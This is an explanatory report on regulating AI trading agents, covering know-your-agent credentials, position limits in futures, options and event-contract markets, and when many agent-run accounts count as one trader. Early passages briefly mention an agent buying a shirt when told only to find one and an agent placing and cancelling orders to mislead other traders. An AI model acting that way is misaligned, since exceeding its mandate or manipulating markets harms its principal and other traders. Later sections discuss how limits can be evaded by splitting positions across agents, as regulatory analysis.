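Hsu and colleagues exclude compliance, fairness and the adequacy of cybersecurity from what a profile certifies. An agent that placed and cancelled orders to mislead other traders might use only permitted actions under working controls, so its profile could show no problems.

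The proposal suits large firms better than a retail customer who connects Claude to a brokerage account, because the customer has no testing department, the AI company doesn't control the account's settings, and the broker didn't choose the model. It is easier to apply to agents inside a broker's own app. For platforms that host many agents, Hsu and colleagues suggest a baseline profile that limits what any of them can do. Robinhood could in principle issue one for its in-app agents, and each agent's profile would build on it. If the baseline turned out to be wrong, every profile built on it would become void.

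American regulators don't require anything similar. Hsu and colleagues note that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI.

### Should the checks be mandatory?

Voluntary checks tend to miss the agents most worth catching, because a thief who has a customer's password will not apply for a credential as a careful vendor would. Even without KYA, a broker can give agents their own connection and try to block them everywhere else, as Schwab is doing. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* therefore goes too far in relaying the argument that, without KYA, it becomes impossible to tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot impersonating one. Still, if every agent's order needed a delegation signed on the customer's own device, a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to connect an agent.

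Another argument is that each firm can verify only the part of a transaction it sees. Fortune gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt when its user told it only to find one. The user's AI company, the shop and the payment firm each lack the evidence to show that the purchase broke the user's instruction. A voluntary standard helps only if all three adopt it. Trading involves a similar chain of firms, and a regulator could require the same record from every firm in it.

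The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the FCA told firms that some agentic products may need authorisation at launch and that others may evolve into regulated ones (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The UK government also plans to consult on a "trust framework" for payments that includes know-your-agent protocols, according to GoCardless's *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*.

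The opposing view is that KYC on the principal is enough. GLEIF, which would benefit from wider use of its credentials, concedes that existing law can already allocate responsibility and liability for what agents do, but it says there is no practical way to prove who delegated what. If the customer answers for every trade, the broker has less need to know which program chose it. The broker can also offer spending limits in its own app without a new credential. Position limits already apply to the trader rather than to each agent.

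For an ordinary retail account, this view seems mostly right. The broker knows the customer, controls the connection and can cut it off. A signed delegation would still help with disputes and stolen logins, but a national registry would add little.

The case for KYA is stronger when an agent serves many principals, like the vendor's agent that trades for 400 customers. A credential that identified the operator would show that the same company ran all 400 connections. Regulators could require the operator's identity without certifying any model.

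A mandate also has to reach agents that don't declare themselves, such as those that log in with the customer's password. Brokers would have to detect and block them, and every false alarm would lock a human out of an account.

### Privacy and cost

A detailed delegation can reveal sensitive information. If a customer authorises an agent to buy 50,000 shares at up to 13 dollars, anyone who sees the document learns the size of the coming order and the highest price the customer will pay. Other traders could buy first and sell to the customer at a profit. Logs of instructions may be even more personal, for example if a customer tells the agent to raise cash for a divorce.

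Gong answers that the firm must have the evidence but needn't make it public, only show it to auditors or supervisors when they need it. A broker could receive just the limits it has to enforce, without the customer's reasons for them. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually let an agent prove that an order complied with a policy without revealing the policy, though Gong regards them as a specialised tool rather than a replacement for ordinary governance.

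Lasting identifiers are a harder problem. If an agent uses the same key at every broker, anyone who can compare the brokers' records can link the customer's accounts. Using a different key at each broker protects the customer's privacy but hides the links an exchange would need to add up the customer's positions. A regulator could hold a list connecting the keys, which would help with position limits, but the list would be a valuable target for hackers.

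Cost depends mostly on who has to issue the credential. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often briefly and on narrow tasks, so their owners may have to create and revoke permissions as needed. Requiring an outside company to approve each permission would be slow and expensive. In the Ford example, the customer's own device signs the delegation, which costs almost nothing. In Retail Banker International, the payments firm Moneyhub proposes that the institution deploying an agent should issue the agent's credential, which would also avoid a separate approval for each task.

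Reliability testing is the main expense. If an independent assessment cost 20,000 dollars, it would make no sense for a customer with 1,700 dollars in an agentic account, but a vendor with 400 customers on one hosted system could spread the cost at 50 dollars each. Hsu and colleagues allow for this by combining cheap basic records for all agents with more expensive tests for the riskier ones.

At a roundtable reported by Clifford Chance (2026), a participant asked for regulatory relief for early-stage and low-volume firms. An exemption for small users would be sensible in trading too, but the threshold would have to apply to the principal's total across all agents. Otherwise, a trader could stay exempt by splitting a large sum among them.

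## The position limit: what it caps and whether it works

A trader whose identity is known can still hold a large enough position to distort a market's price. Position limits are the main rule against this in futures markets. Congress first authorised them in 1936, and they apply equally to positions built by people and by programs.

### What the limits are meant to prevent

The classic danger is a corner. Suppose wheat futures are about to expire and the approved warehouses hold enough wheat to fulfil 10,000 contracts, but one trader is long 12,000. After delivering all the wheat, the traders on the short side still owe 2,000 contracts, which they have to buy back from that trader at whatever price the trader sets. A squeeze is similar, but the trader doesn't need to control the whole supply, because scarce wheat and a large long position can be enough to make the shorts overpay. If no trader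 could hold more than 2,500 contracts, nobody would have this power alone.

Section 6a of title 7, the U.S. Code's *Excessive speculation* provision, directs the CFTC to limit speculation that causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in a commodity's price. Exchanges have a narrower duty to reduce the threat of manipulation and congestion, especially in the delivery month. A limit could prevent corners and still do nothing about ordinary volatility.

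### How a limit differs from other controls

Futures exchanges and brokers use several controls that people easily confuse with position limits.

| Control | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | The net position a trader holds | The trader breaks the rules, unless exempt |
| Accountability level | The position a trader holds | The exchange may demand an explanation and order the trader to stop adding or to reduce |
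| Reportable level | The position a trader holds | The broker or clearing firm reports it to the exchange |
| Order-size limit | A single order | The system rejects the order |
| Margin | The deposit behind a position | The broker asks for more money or closes the position |

An order-size limit won't stop an agent from building a large position through many small orders, and margin requirements won't either if the customer has enough cash.

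CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) explains how the exchange measures positions against its limits. The limit on S&P 500 futures is 60,000 contracts, net across all expiry months. A trader who is long 32,000 for September, long 30,000 for December and short 1,000 for March has a net position of 61,000, which is 1,000 over the limit. The limit applies throughout the day, so the trader has still violated it even if they sell the excess before the close.

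CME doesn't count unfilled orders toward its position limit. An agent that leaves buy orders at several prices could therefore exceed the limit if a sudden fall in price fills them all within seconds. Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts, has a stricter rule that bars traders from entering a bid that would break the limit if somebody accepted it. Kalshi's rule is easier to build into software, which only has to add its open orders to its position before sending another.

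A trader who exceeds a position limit is liable whatever the reason. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation from the futures industry's trade association, calls violations strict liability offences, for which intent is irrelevant. In September 2025 the exchange ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 and took $6,729 of its profit for exceeding the limit of its exemption during the day. Because enforcement requires proof only of what the trader held, and not of what the customer or the model intended, position limits avoid a problem that AI agents create for manipulation law.

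### The formulas

The CFTC adopted the current federal rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), in late 2020. It covers 25 physical commodities, including wheat, crude oil and gold, and has separate formulas for the spot month (the period just before a contract expires) and for earlier months.

In the spot month, the limit is at most 25 per cent of deliverable supply, the amount of the commodity that sellers could deliver. If warehouses hold enough wheat for 10,000 contracts, the limit can't exceed 2,500. For some commodities, the limit falls as expiry approaches. CME's limit for live cattle, for example, steps down from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200, according to the CFTC's *Appendix E to Part 150*.

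Outside the spot month, the limit depends on open interest:

- **Up to 50,000 contracts:** limit = 10% × open interest
- **Above 50,000 contracts:** limit = 5,000 + 2.5% × (open interest − 50,000)

For a market with open interest of 400,000, the limit is 5,000 + 8,750 = 13,750 contracts. One trader can therefore hold about 3.4 per cent of this market, compared with 10 per cent of a small one. CME's limit for corn is 57,800 contracts, which by the same formula corresponds to open interest of about 2.16 million. At 4 dollars a bushel, those contracts would cover nearly 1.2 billion dollars of corn.

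The federal formula for earlier months applies to only nine agricultural commodities. For most other physical commodities, exchanges choose their own approach. The CFTC's *Appendix F to Part 150* lists several acceptable ones, including the same formula, a ceiling of about 5,000 contracts, or an accountability level with no fixed limit.

A trader can also hold more than a limit's stated number. The spot-month limit for natural gas is 2,000 contracts, but for contracts that settle in cash, it applies separately to each of three exchanges and to private swaps. A trader can hold another 2,000 of the contract that settles by delivery, for a total of 10,000 contracts without any exemption.

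### The hedging exemption

A grain company that owns 100 million bushels of wheat loses money if the price falls. It can protect itself by selling 20,000 futures contracts of 5,000 bushels each, because its futures position gains roughly what the wheat loses. A limit of 13,750 contracts would leave part of the wheat unprotected, so the law exempts "bona fide" hedges. Certain spreads, which are offsetting positions in related contracts, are also exempt.

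At CME, a company normally applies for an exemption before it exceeds the limit. If the need was sudden, it can apply up to five business days afterwards and explain why. The exchange may refuse if it thinks the company could not close the position in an orderly way, and a refusal makes the earlier excess a violation. The company must also renew its exemption every year.

The exemption depends on facts that don't appear in the trading account. If the company sells its wheat and nobody tells the agent that manages its hedges, the same 20,000 contracts become a speculative position well above the limit. A company that uses an agent to manage its hedges needs to connect it to accurate inventory records, and probably needs a person to check them.

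### Limits in Europe, on options and in India

The European Union's baseline limit is 25 per cent of deliverable supply near expiry and 25 per cent of open interest in other months. National regulators can adjust it, generally to between 5 and 35 per cent. In a market with open interest of 400,000 contracts, the baseline for other months is 100,000, over seven times the American figure. The EU applied limits to all commodity derivatives in 2018, then narrowed them in 2021 to agricultural products and the most important of the other contracts.

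US options on shares have position limits too, which matters because Robinhood's agents can already trade options. The standard limits range from 25,000 to 250,000 contracts, depending on how heavily the shares trade and how many exist. Each contract normally covers 100 shares. Calls (options to buy) that a trader has bought count together with puts (options to sell) that the trader has sold, since both positions gain when the share price rises.

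India tightened its controls on index options in 2025, during a dispute with the American trading firm Jane Street. In an interim order that July, the Indian regulator SEBI alleged that the firm had manipulated the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. On 17 January 2024, according to SEBI, it proceeded in three steps:

1. It bought shares and futures worth about 44 billion rupees, pushing the index up.
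2. It built up options equivalent to a short position of about 321 billion rupees in the index.
3. It sold the shares and futures later in the day, pushing the index down.

SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options. SEBI barred the firm from the market and impounded 48 billion rupees (about 570 million dollars). Jane Street denied manipulation, called its trades arbitrage, and appealed. It regained access after depositing the money.

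SEBI's new rules limit a trader's net position in options on one index to 15 billion rupees at the end of the day and, since October 2025, 50 billion during the day. The position SEBI described was more than six times the daytime limit. An end-of-day limit alone would probably have missed it, because options that expire that afternoon are no longer part of the position at the end of the day. But Indian exchanges check the daytime limit with at least four random snapshots, so an agent that built and closed a position between two of them could go undetected.

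### Event contracts

Kalshi measures a position by the most the trader could lose on it. Its earlier limit was 25,000 dollars per member on each contract, according to Kalshi's *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023). A limit on losses allows larger payouts on less likely events. With 25,000 dollars, a trader could buy 50,000 contracts at 50 cents and collect 50,000 dollars if the event happened. At 10 cents, the same money would buy 250,000 contracts and could return 250,000 dollars. Traders therefore gain most from causing an event if they bought when it seemed unlikely. Kalshi bans trading by people who can influence the outcome, but it has to identify them to enforce the ban.

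Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) moved the exchange to accountability levels but let it keep the power to set fixed limits on particular contracts. Firms that commit to quoting prices get higher levels. Kalshi argued that limits can distort prices and that accountability gives it a fuller view of a member's risk. It also had a commercial reason to prefer the looser system, because exchanges earn fees from trading.

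Brokers must regularly give Kalshi the names of customers whose positions exceed a reportable level, plus any other identity information it requests, so trading through a broker does not hide a customer's large position from the exchange, even when an agent places the trades.

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a March request for comments, asked whether event contracts need different limits and how exchanges should combine positions in similar contracts. For example, a trader could buy one contract on whether the central bank will cut interest rates in June and another on whether rates will be below 4 per cent in July. Separate limits would let the trader make nearly the same bet twice. In June the agency proposed a rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), but the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026)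 describes it as dealing with which event contracts exchanges may list.

### Capping the whole market

Blockchain derivatives venues mainly offer perpetual futures, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. These venues often can't enforce a limit per person because they don't know who their traders are. Many cap open interest instead.

The caps mostly protect the exchange. Perpl's *Limiting Open Interest* explains that a larger market raises the risk that the exchange becomes insolvent, so Perpl also raises its margin requirements as a market approaches its cap. In March 2025, a trader on Hyperliquid, one of the largest such exchanges, let a losing short position in a small token called JELLY pass to the exchange's own fund while the token's price soared. The fund faced a loss of over $10 million until Hyperliquid's operators closed the market at a lower price. A tighter cap would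 have reduced the amount at stake.

Hyperliquid now lets outside developers launch markets, and its *HIP-3 deployer actions* shows that these developers set a cap for each asset. CryptoSlate's *Anyone can now create Hyperliquid perp contracts with $20M* reports caps on both dollar value and number of units, with another set covering all of a developer's markets together. The total outstanding in these markets reached a record in March, according to The Block's *Hyperliquid's HIP-3 open interest jumps 25% in one week to $1.74 billion* (2026), and crude oil and silver were among the most popular assets on the largest platform. A trader who reaches the limit on oil futures at a regulated exchange could continue adding to the position in these markets.

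The table compares a limit of 1,000 contracts per person with a cap of 10,000 on the whole market.

| Who wants to buy | Limit of 1,000 per person | Cap of 10,000 for the market |
|---|---|---|
| One trader who wants 9,500 | Allows 1,000 | Allows 9,500 |
| The same trader, using ten names the venue can't connect | Allows 9,500 | Allows 9,500 |
| Twenty unrelated traders who want 1,000 each | Allows all 20,000 | Allows 10,000 |

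Suppose the first trader holds 9,500 contracts and somebody else holds the other 500, so the market has reached its cap of 10,000. An airline wants to buy 1,000 contracts to protect itself against rising fuel prices. It finds a new seller, but the venue blocks their trade because it would create new contracts. Synthetix's *OI limits* describes this rule on another venue, which blocks a trade only if it would raise open interest above the cap. The airline has to buy from someone who already holds contracts, and the first trader holds 95 per cent of them. That trader can demand a high price, unless the airline can get similar protection elsewhere.

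If total open interest is capped at 10,000 contracts, nobody can hold more than that, however many accounts they open. For a physically delivered commodity, a regulator could therefore prevent corners without checking identities by setting the cap well below deliverable supply. But this would leave many genuine hedgers without contracts, so a low cap makes more sense for a small token than for wheat.

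### Do position limits work?

The evidence on corners comes mostly from individual cases. In 1989 the Italian company Ferruzzi held a soybean position several times the speculative limit under a hedging exemption, until the CFTC withdrew the exemption and the exchange ordered the company to sell. Craig Pirrong, in *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets* (2004), compared soybean prices from that period with the usual price relationships between delivery dates and locations, and concluded that they were consistent with manipulation. The case supports the idea that very large positions are dangerous near expiry. It can't show how many corners the limits have prevented, because there is no record of the corners that traders never attempted.

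The hedge fund Amaranth shows how a trader can get around a position limit. In August 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange told the fund to reduce its natural gas positions. A Senate investigation found that Amaranth moved to ICE, which then had no such limits, and increased its total position. It collapsed the next month with losses of around 6 billion dollars. Regulators later extended limits to more venues, but the growth of oil trading on Hyperliquid gives traders a similar way around them.

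Using limits to calm prices has less support. *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris, 2016) used CFTC data from 2005 to 2009, separated by type of trader, and found that hedge funds' trading tended to reduce volatility. *Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices* (Singleton, 2014), however, found that growth in index investors' positions tended to precede rises in oil futures. *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices* (Hamilton and Wu, 2015) re-examined that relationship and found that it did not hold outside the original period. It also found no such effect in agricultural markets. All three papers test the premise behind the limits, that speculation moves prices, rather than the limits themselves.

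China provided a more direct test in September 2015, when it limited speculators to opening ten contracts a day in each stock-index future. Futures trading fell by more than 90 per cent. *Index Futures Trading Restrictions and Spot Market Quality* (Han and Liang, 2017) found that trading conditions worsened for shares in the affected indexes compared with other shares. But the restriction was far tighter than an ordinary position limit, and China raised margins sharply at the same time.

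The CFTC found its current limits necessary because the 25 contracts matter to the national economy and to the markets for the physical goods, and did not rely on a measured fall in volatility. ESMA's 2020 review of the European limits found little effect on established markets but problems for new and thinly traded ones. The case is strongest for spot-month limits on goods that traders deliver, where a large position gives obvious power over price, and much weaker for limits that apply all year.

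### Should agents have limits of their own?

One simple proposal is to give AI agents a lower position limit than human traders. To have much effect, the limit would have to apply to the combined holdings of all of a customer's agents. If the limit were 250 contracts for each agent and 1,000 for a person, for example, a customer could hold 1,000 by running four copies of an agent.

The harm that a position causes is a weak reason to set a lower limit for agents than for people, because a corner costs short sellers just as much if a person built it. A better reason is that agents can build positions quickly and make mistakes overnight, when nobody is watching. But a lower limit for agents would encourage traders to hide their use of them, for example by having a person press the button on each order.

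A lower accountability level would suit this risk better than a lower limit. In the market with a limit of 13,750 contracts, an agent's position might trigger a review at 3,500. The agent would pause until a person at the firm confirmed that the position was intentional, and could then continue up to the normal limit. A person would have to answer the review, because it would be useless if another agent did. An honest firm would lose little and would have less reason to conceal its software.

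Brokers can also cap the money an agent controls, as the lawmakers' letter to the SEC suggested. For event contracts, a funding cap is effectively a position limit. Kalshi's traders must deposit their maximum possible loss in advance, so an agent with 1,700 dollars, roughly the average at Robinhood, can buy at most 17,000 contracts at 10 cents. The CFTC asked in March whether exchanges should be able to offer these contracts on margin. If the deposit were a fifth of the price, the same money would support 85,000 contracts, and the funding cap would have to be a fifth as large to have the same effect. In ordinary futures, where margin is standard, a funding cap limits position size only loosely.

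Small accounts run by AI agents are unlikely to move corn prices, but fifteen of average size together hold about as much money as Kalshi once allowed a member to risk on a contract. That may be enough to move prices in thinly traded event contracts and small tokens. Special limits would therefore be most useful in these markets, and they should probably apply to human traders as well.

The cheapest improvement would be for brokers to check positions before sending an agent's orders. The broker would add the new order to the customer's holdings and open orders, compare the total with the exchange's limit, and reject anything over it. This would stop accidental violations at one broker, but it would miss contracts the customer holds elsewhere.

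## Common control: when many accounts count as one trader

A broker can add up the positions a customer holds with it, but the law on position limits requires a trader to count positions at every broker, and sometimes positions in accounts that belong to other people. The CFTC's rule on which positions count together, Regulation 150.4, was written long before AI agents, with investment funds, families and company groups in mind.

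### The grounds for aggregation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018) gives four grounds for aggregation, and the CFTC's 2021 overhaul of position limits left them unchanged. Any one of them is enough:

- **Control:** a trader must count all positions in any account whose trading the trader controls, directly or indirectly.
- **Ownership:** a trader must count all positions in any account in which the trader owns 10 per cent or more.
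- **Agreement:** people who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one person.
- **Identical strategies:** a person who holds or controls positions in several accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add those positions together.

Under the ownership ground, Dev must count all of Harbour's contracts, even though Dev's 20 per cent stake in the company was too small for a broker to identify Dev under the due diligence rule. If Harbour holds 8,000 wheat contracts and Dev personally holds 6,000, Dev's total is 14,000, which is over a limit of 13,750.

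An investor with stakes in several funds that follow identical strategies must count a share of each fund's position in proportion to the stake, however small, according to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016). For example, if an investor owns 5 per cent of each of ten such funds, and each fund holds 6,000 contracts, the investor must count 300 from each, or 3,000 in all.

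Exchanges use similar tests in their own rules. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the control and 10 per cent tests to accountability levels as well as to fixed limits.

### Exemptions for independent decisions

Dev may be able to keep Harbour's contracts out of the total. An owner qualifies for an exemption if the owner and the company don't know each other's trading decisions, use separately developed trading systems, and share no employees who control trading. They also need written procedures to keep their trades secret from each other, including separate physical locations.

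Another exemption is for firms that hire outside managers. A fund operator, bank or insurance company need not add its own positions to those that an "independent account controller" manages for it. Under eCFR's *Definitions* (2026), the controller must be a person who meets these conditions:

1. The firm has authorised the controller to make trading decisions without its day-to-day direction.
2. The firm keeps only as much control as it needs to supervise the controller properly.
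3. The controller trades independently of the firm and of its other controllers.
4. The controller has no knowledge of the other controllers' trading decisions.
5. The controller is registered, for example as a commodity trading advisor, or manages a fund of certain exempt kinds.

With a limit of 13,750 contracts, an insurer that hired three such managers could hold up to 41,250 contracts through them. Each manager's total across all clients must still stay within the limit. The exemption also does not apply to contracts that settle by delivery during the spot month, when a corner is most dangerous.

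### What the CFTC's staff have agreed not to enforce

CFTC staff have partly suspended these rules through no-action letters, in which they promise not to recommend enforcement if a trader meets certain conditions. The latest is Letter 25-21 of July 2025. Three trade associations (FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, 2025) had asked for it that June because the previous relief was due to expire on 12 August. They argued that the relief made the exemptions commercially practical and still let the CFTC monitor traders.

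The CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022) protects a trader who does not add up accounts with identical strategies, unless the trader set them up "to willfully circumvent applicable position limits". The new letter continues these terms, so the investor in ten funds can normally ignore the 3,000 contracts. Staff have offered this protection since August 2017, six months after the rule took effect.

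The letter also lets a trader rely on an exemption without notifying the CFTC unless the agency or an exchange asks, in which case the trader has five business days to reply. This reduces paperwork for traders, but it leaves the CFTC without a list of who is treating related accounts as separate.

Earlier letters had expiry dates, but Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that this one lasts until the CFTC adopts a rule on aggregation. It was still in force in May 2026, when the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) noted that traders were not filing the reports that Regulation 150.4 requires. No replacement seems close. Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to make separate relief on large-trader forms permanent, but nothing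 on aggregation.

The relief matters less for AI agents than it might seem to, because it leaves the control, ownership and agreement grounds in place. Copies of one agent are very likely to follow identical strategies, and it would be hard to prove that somebody copied them to evade a limit. But a person who runs copies in their own accounts must still add up the positions.

### The Hunt brothers' soybeans

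The leading case on agreement concerns Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers who ran the Hunt Energy Corporation. In 1977 a trader, or a group acting together, could hold at most three million bushels of soybean futures. Swygert (1979), in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al*, the opinion of a federal appeals court, describes how the family came to hold almost eight times that amount:

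- **August 1976:** each brother was consistently holding three million bushels, the most that one person could hold.
- **Early 1977:** over six weeks, each brother made eight trades on the same days as the other, through the same broker, at nearly the same prices and in nearly the same quantities.
- **25 February:** with both brothers at the limit, Nelson bought 750,000 bushels in his son Houston's name. On 3 March he bought another 750,000 for accounts he had opened for his three daughters.
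- **1 March:** William and his wife transferred their interests in a company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. Less than a week later one of the sons, Douglas, began buying soybeans for himself and through the company.
- **14 April:** the family held more than 23 million bushels.

The brothers' matching trades were only part of the evidence. An employee of their company prepared statements that combined both brothers' holdings and profits, and later added the trades of Nelson's children. The children had not opened their accounts, placed the first orders or arranged the financing. Their bank accounts could not cover their first purchases, so Nelson transferred the funds without interest. William advanced money to both Nelson and Douglas.

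The appeals court upheld the finding that the Hunt family had broken the limit together. The Hunts argued that the CFTC had to prove they intended to move prices or exceed the limit, but the court found no such requirement in the statute. The CFTC only had to show that they acted in concert and that their combined holdings exceeded the limit.

### Advice among relatives and friends

The CFTC had less success against Gary Bielfeldt, a broker in Peoria, Illinois. *In the Matter of Gary K. Bielfeldt*, the agency's 2004 decision on appeal, concerns corn trading after the 1993 Midwestern floods. Bielfeldt thought official forecasts understated the damage to the crop. By 1 October, the accounts he owned or managed together held one contract less than the overall limit of 15 million bushels.

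After touring the flooded fields, Bielfeldt urged his family, friends and clients to consider buying corn. His wife Carlotta opened accounts that he did not manage and soon reached the position limits herself. Two daughters and five friends or associates also bought corn through their own accounts. Bielfeldt sold the corn in accounts he managed for his wife, his daughters and several of the friends, which made room under the limit to buy more for other accounts. Carlotta made over 4.3 million dollars, and the seven others made over 4.5 million combined.

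The Chicago Board of Trade investigated at the time and found insufficient reason to add the accounts together. The CFTC's staff disagreed and brought a case. An administrative judge found that Bielfeldt controlled his wife's trading but had no agreement with the other seven. The CFTC's commissioners reversed the finding about his wife, agreed with the judge about the others, and dismissed the complaint for lack of proof.

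The commissioners used a list of signs of common control from an earlier case, *Volume Investors*, which includes similar trading patterns, family or business ties, a shared broker, shared financing, shared records, access to one another's account information, and a trader's inexperience. The people in Bielfeldt's circle had such ties, made similar trades and shared a broker. But they had traded with their own money, apart from one loan of 30,000 dollars, and they had built positions of different sizes and sold them at different times. Carlotta had begun with options, against her husband's advice, and left the market while he was still trading.

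The decision compares them with traders who lost such cases. Samuel Cohen's broker marked orders for four people's accounts with Cohen's name or initials and sent Cohen all the confirmations. In another case, J. H. Kent advanced more than $1.25 million, without security, to a son-in-law who earned $14,000 a year and had never traded before.

The commissioners were generous to Bielfeldt. His sales from the managed accounts look planned, since they came just as the same people began buying for themselves, and even the administrative judge thought they might "raise an eyebrow". But the decision establishes that advice is not control, even when the customer follows it closely and the adviser has already reached the limit, provided the customer can assess the advice independently and does so. Many people who use trading agents would find it hard to show that they meet this condition.

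### Three ways to run many agents

The table applies the four grounds to three arrangements. In the last, one principal gives several agents separate mandates and forbids them to communicate.

| Ground | One person runs 1,000 agents in 1,000 accounts | A vendor's agent trades for 1,000 unrelated customers | One principal, several agents with separate mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes for the vendor, if it directs the trades | Probably |
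| 10% ownership | Yes, if the accounts are the person's own | No | Yes |
| Agreement | Not needed | Not from hiring the same vendor alone | Not needed |
| Identical strategies | Yes if the agents are copies, but this adds nothing | Yes for the vendor, but staff enforce it only against wilful evasion | Depends on the mandates |

The simplest case is one person who owns a thousand accounts, each traded by a different agent. If each account holds 20 wheat contracts, the person holds 20,000 and has broken a limit of 13,750. The positions are added together because one person owns all the accounts, even if each agent chose its own trades without information about the others. Putting the accounts in friends' names wouldn't avoid the limit if the person still funded and instructed the agents, because the person would still control the trading.

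A court would probably reject the argument that the software, rather than the person using it, controls such accounts. Regulation 150.4 doesn't define control. The CFTC's reporting rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), define it as "to actually direct" the trading of an account, and a person who sets an agent's goal and then leaves it to trade is not directing each trade. But Regulation 150.4 also covers indirect control, and traders could otherwise easily avoid a limit by automating their decisions.

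**The vendor's agent** is a harder case. Each customer owns one account and has no say over the others, so no customer has to count anyone else's contracts. Hiring the same vendor doesn't amount to an agreement either. The trial court in the Hunt case observed that investors who rely on the same adviser may trade at the same time and still act independently.

How the limit applies to the vendor depends on how much the vendor decides. If it picks the strategy and its agent trades without asking, it controls all 1,000 accounts in the ordinary sense of the word. Under the reporting rules, an account is "discretionary" if someone can place orders in it without the customer's specific consent, and two or more such accounts that follow a common plan are a managed account program. The vendor must then keep the accounts' combined position within a single limit of 13,750 contracts. If each customer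 held 14 contracts, the total of 14,000 would break that limit, even though the vendor owned none of them.

If customers write their own instructions and approve each order, the vendor looks more like Bielfeldt, who gave advice. Most products will fall somewhere between advice and control. A customer who approves 300 orders in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not assessing any of them, so the CFTC could argue that the vendor indirectly controls the account. That argument is much weaker against a company that only supplies a general-purpose model that unconnected people use for their own strategies.

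A futures broker that offers its own agents may not qualify for the exemption that lets brokers leave customers' accounts out of their totals. The exemption applies only if a person other than the broker or its affiliates directs the trading, and if each decision is independent of decisions in the broker's other accounts. A customer who gives detailed instructions could be that person. If the broker's agent picks the trades, nobody outside the broker is directing them.

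A trading company that gives its agents separate mandates is like the insurer with three managers. It might tell one agent to follow the weather, another exports and a third price trends, and block all messages between them. Because the company owns every account, it must add up the positions in them unless the agents qualify as independent account controllers.

Under the current rules, an AI agent can't be a controller, because a controller must be a person and software doesn't fit the CFTC's definition of a person, which ChanRobles reproduces, or FinCEN's. Software also can't register as an adviser. The staff relief doesn't change this. It accepts some advisers who are exempt from registration, and it extends the exemption to principals outside the listed types of firm if their controller acts in a fiduciary capacity. That means the controller has a legal duty of loyalty to the principal,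 but an AI agent owes no legal duties to anyone.

The company could instead hire three separate firms, each acting as the controller and using its own agent as a tool. This could work if the firms were registered, traded independently and knew nothing of one another's decisions. If the firms were affiliated, they would also need separately developed trading systems and separate physical locations. It is unclear whether two systems built on the same AI model are separately developed. Separate offices also provide little physical separation if both agents run in the same data centre.

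The present rule is safer than letting software qualify, though there is a reasonable case for the change. A company can check that two agents exchanged no messages more easily than it can check that two managers never talked. But outside managers cost money and have reputations to protect, which discourages traders from hiring them just to multiply a limit. An extra agent costs almost nothing, and one owner would keep all the profits from moving the price.

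Forbidding the agents to communicate may even cause a violation. If each of the three agents buys 5,000 contracts, each is well within the limit, but the company holds 15,000 and exceeds it. The company is liable even though nobody intended the total and no agent knew of it. It needs a separate program that adds up all the positions and can block an order. The program can also offset one agent's long positions against another's short ones.

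### Who can see the total

A broker sees only the accounts it carries, so the CFTC collects reports from all brokers to identify traders who are over the limit.

The reportable level, which applies to positions at the close of the day, is 150 contracts for wheat, 250 for corn, 350 for crude oil, and 25 for commodities without a level of their own. Brokers and clearing firms must identify the owners and controllers of the accounts involved. *Ownership and Control Reports, Forms 102/102S, 40/40S, and 71* (CFTC, 2013) added a volume trigger, which makes an account reportable if it trades 50 or more contracts of one product on one exchange in a day, even if it ends the day with no position.

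Before the 2013 rule, the CFTC's trade data had account numbers but no names, and its data on large positions had traders' names but no trading account numbers. The rule connected the two through Form 102, which brokers and clearing firms file. Large traders also report on Form 40 who owns and controls their positions. For omnibus accounts, the CFTC can use Form 71 to demand details of the pooled accounts from the intermediary.

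Suppose the person with 1,000 accounts spreads them over ten brokers, so that each broker carries 100 accounts with 20 wheat contracts apiece. If each broker knows that one person controls its 100 accounts, it treats them as a single account of 2,000 contracts and reports it. The CFTC can then match the name on the ten reports and add the positions to get 20,000 contracts.

If the brokers believe that the accounts belong to 1,000 independent people, they file no reports, and the CFTC has no name to match. Each account's 20 contracts are below the reporting level of 150, and an account can build that position without trading 50 contracts in a day. The CFTC still receives the exchanges' trade records and may notice a pattern, but it would be looking for small trades among millions. The system is much better at finding one trader with a few large accounts than a hidden controller with many small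 ones.

The vendor's customers could also go unnoticed because of an honest mistake. The reporting forms define the controller of a trading account as a natural person, so a broker can't enter an agent's name. It might enter the customer's name instead, which would be correct if the customer directs the agent but misleading if the vendor makes the decisions. The broker is well placed to spot the mistake if 100 of its customers have authorised the same vendor's software. It could ask who at the vendor directs the trading and report that person as the controller.

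Form 40 can also be out of date. The rule requires large traders to keep it current, but CFTC staff relief lets them wait until the agency asks for an update, which Dechert says it usually does every two or three years. Control of a trading agent can change within a day if a customer switches vendors or a vendor sells its business.

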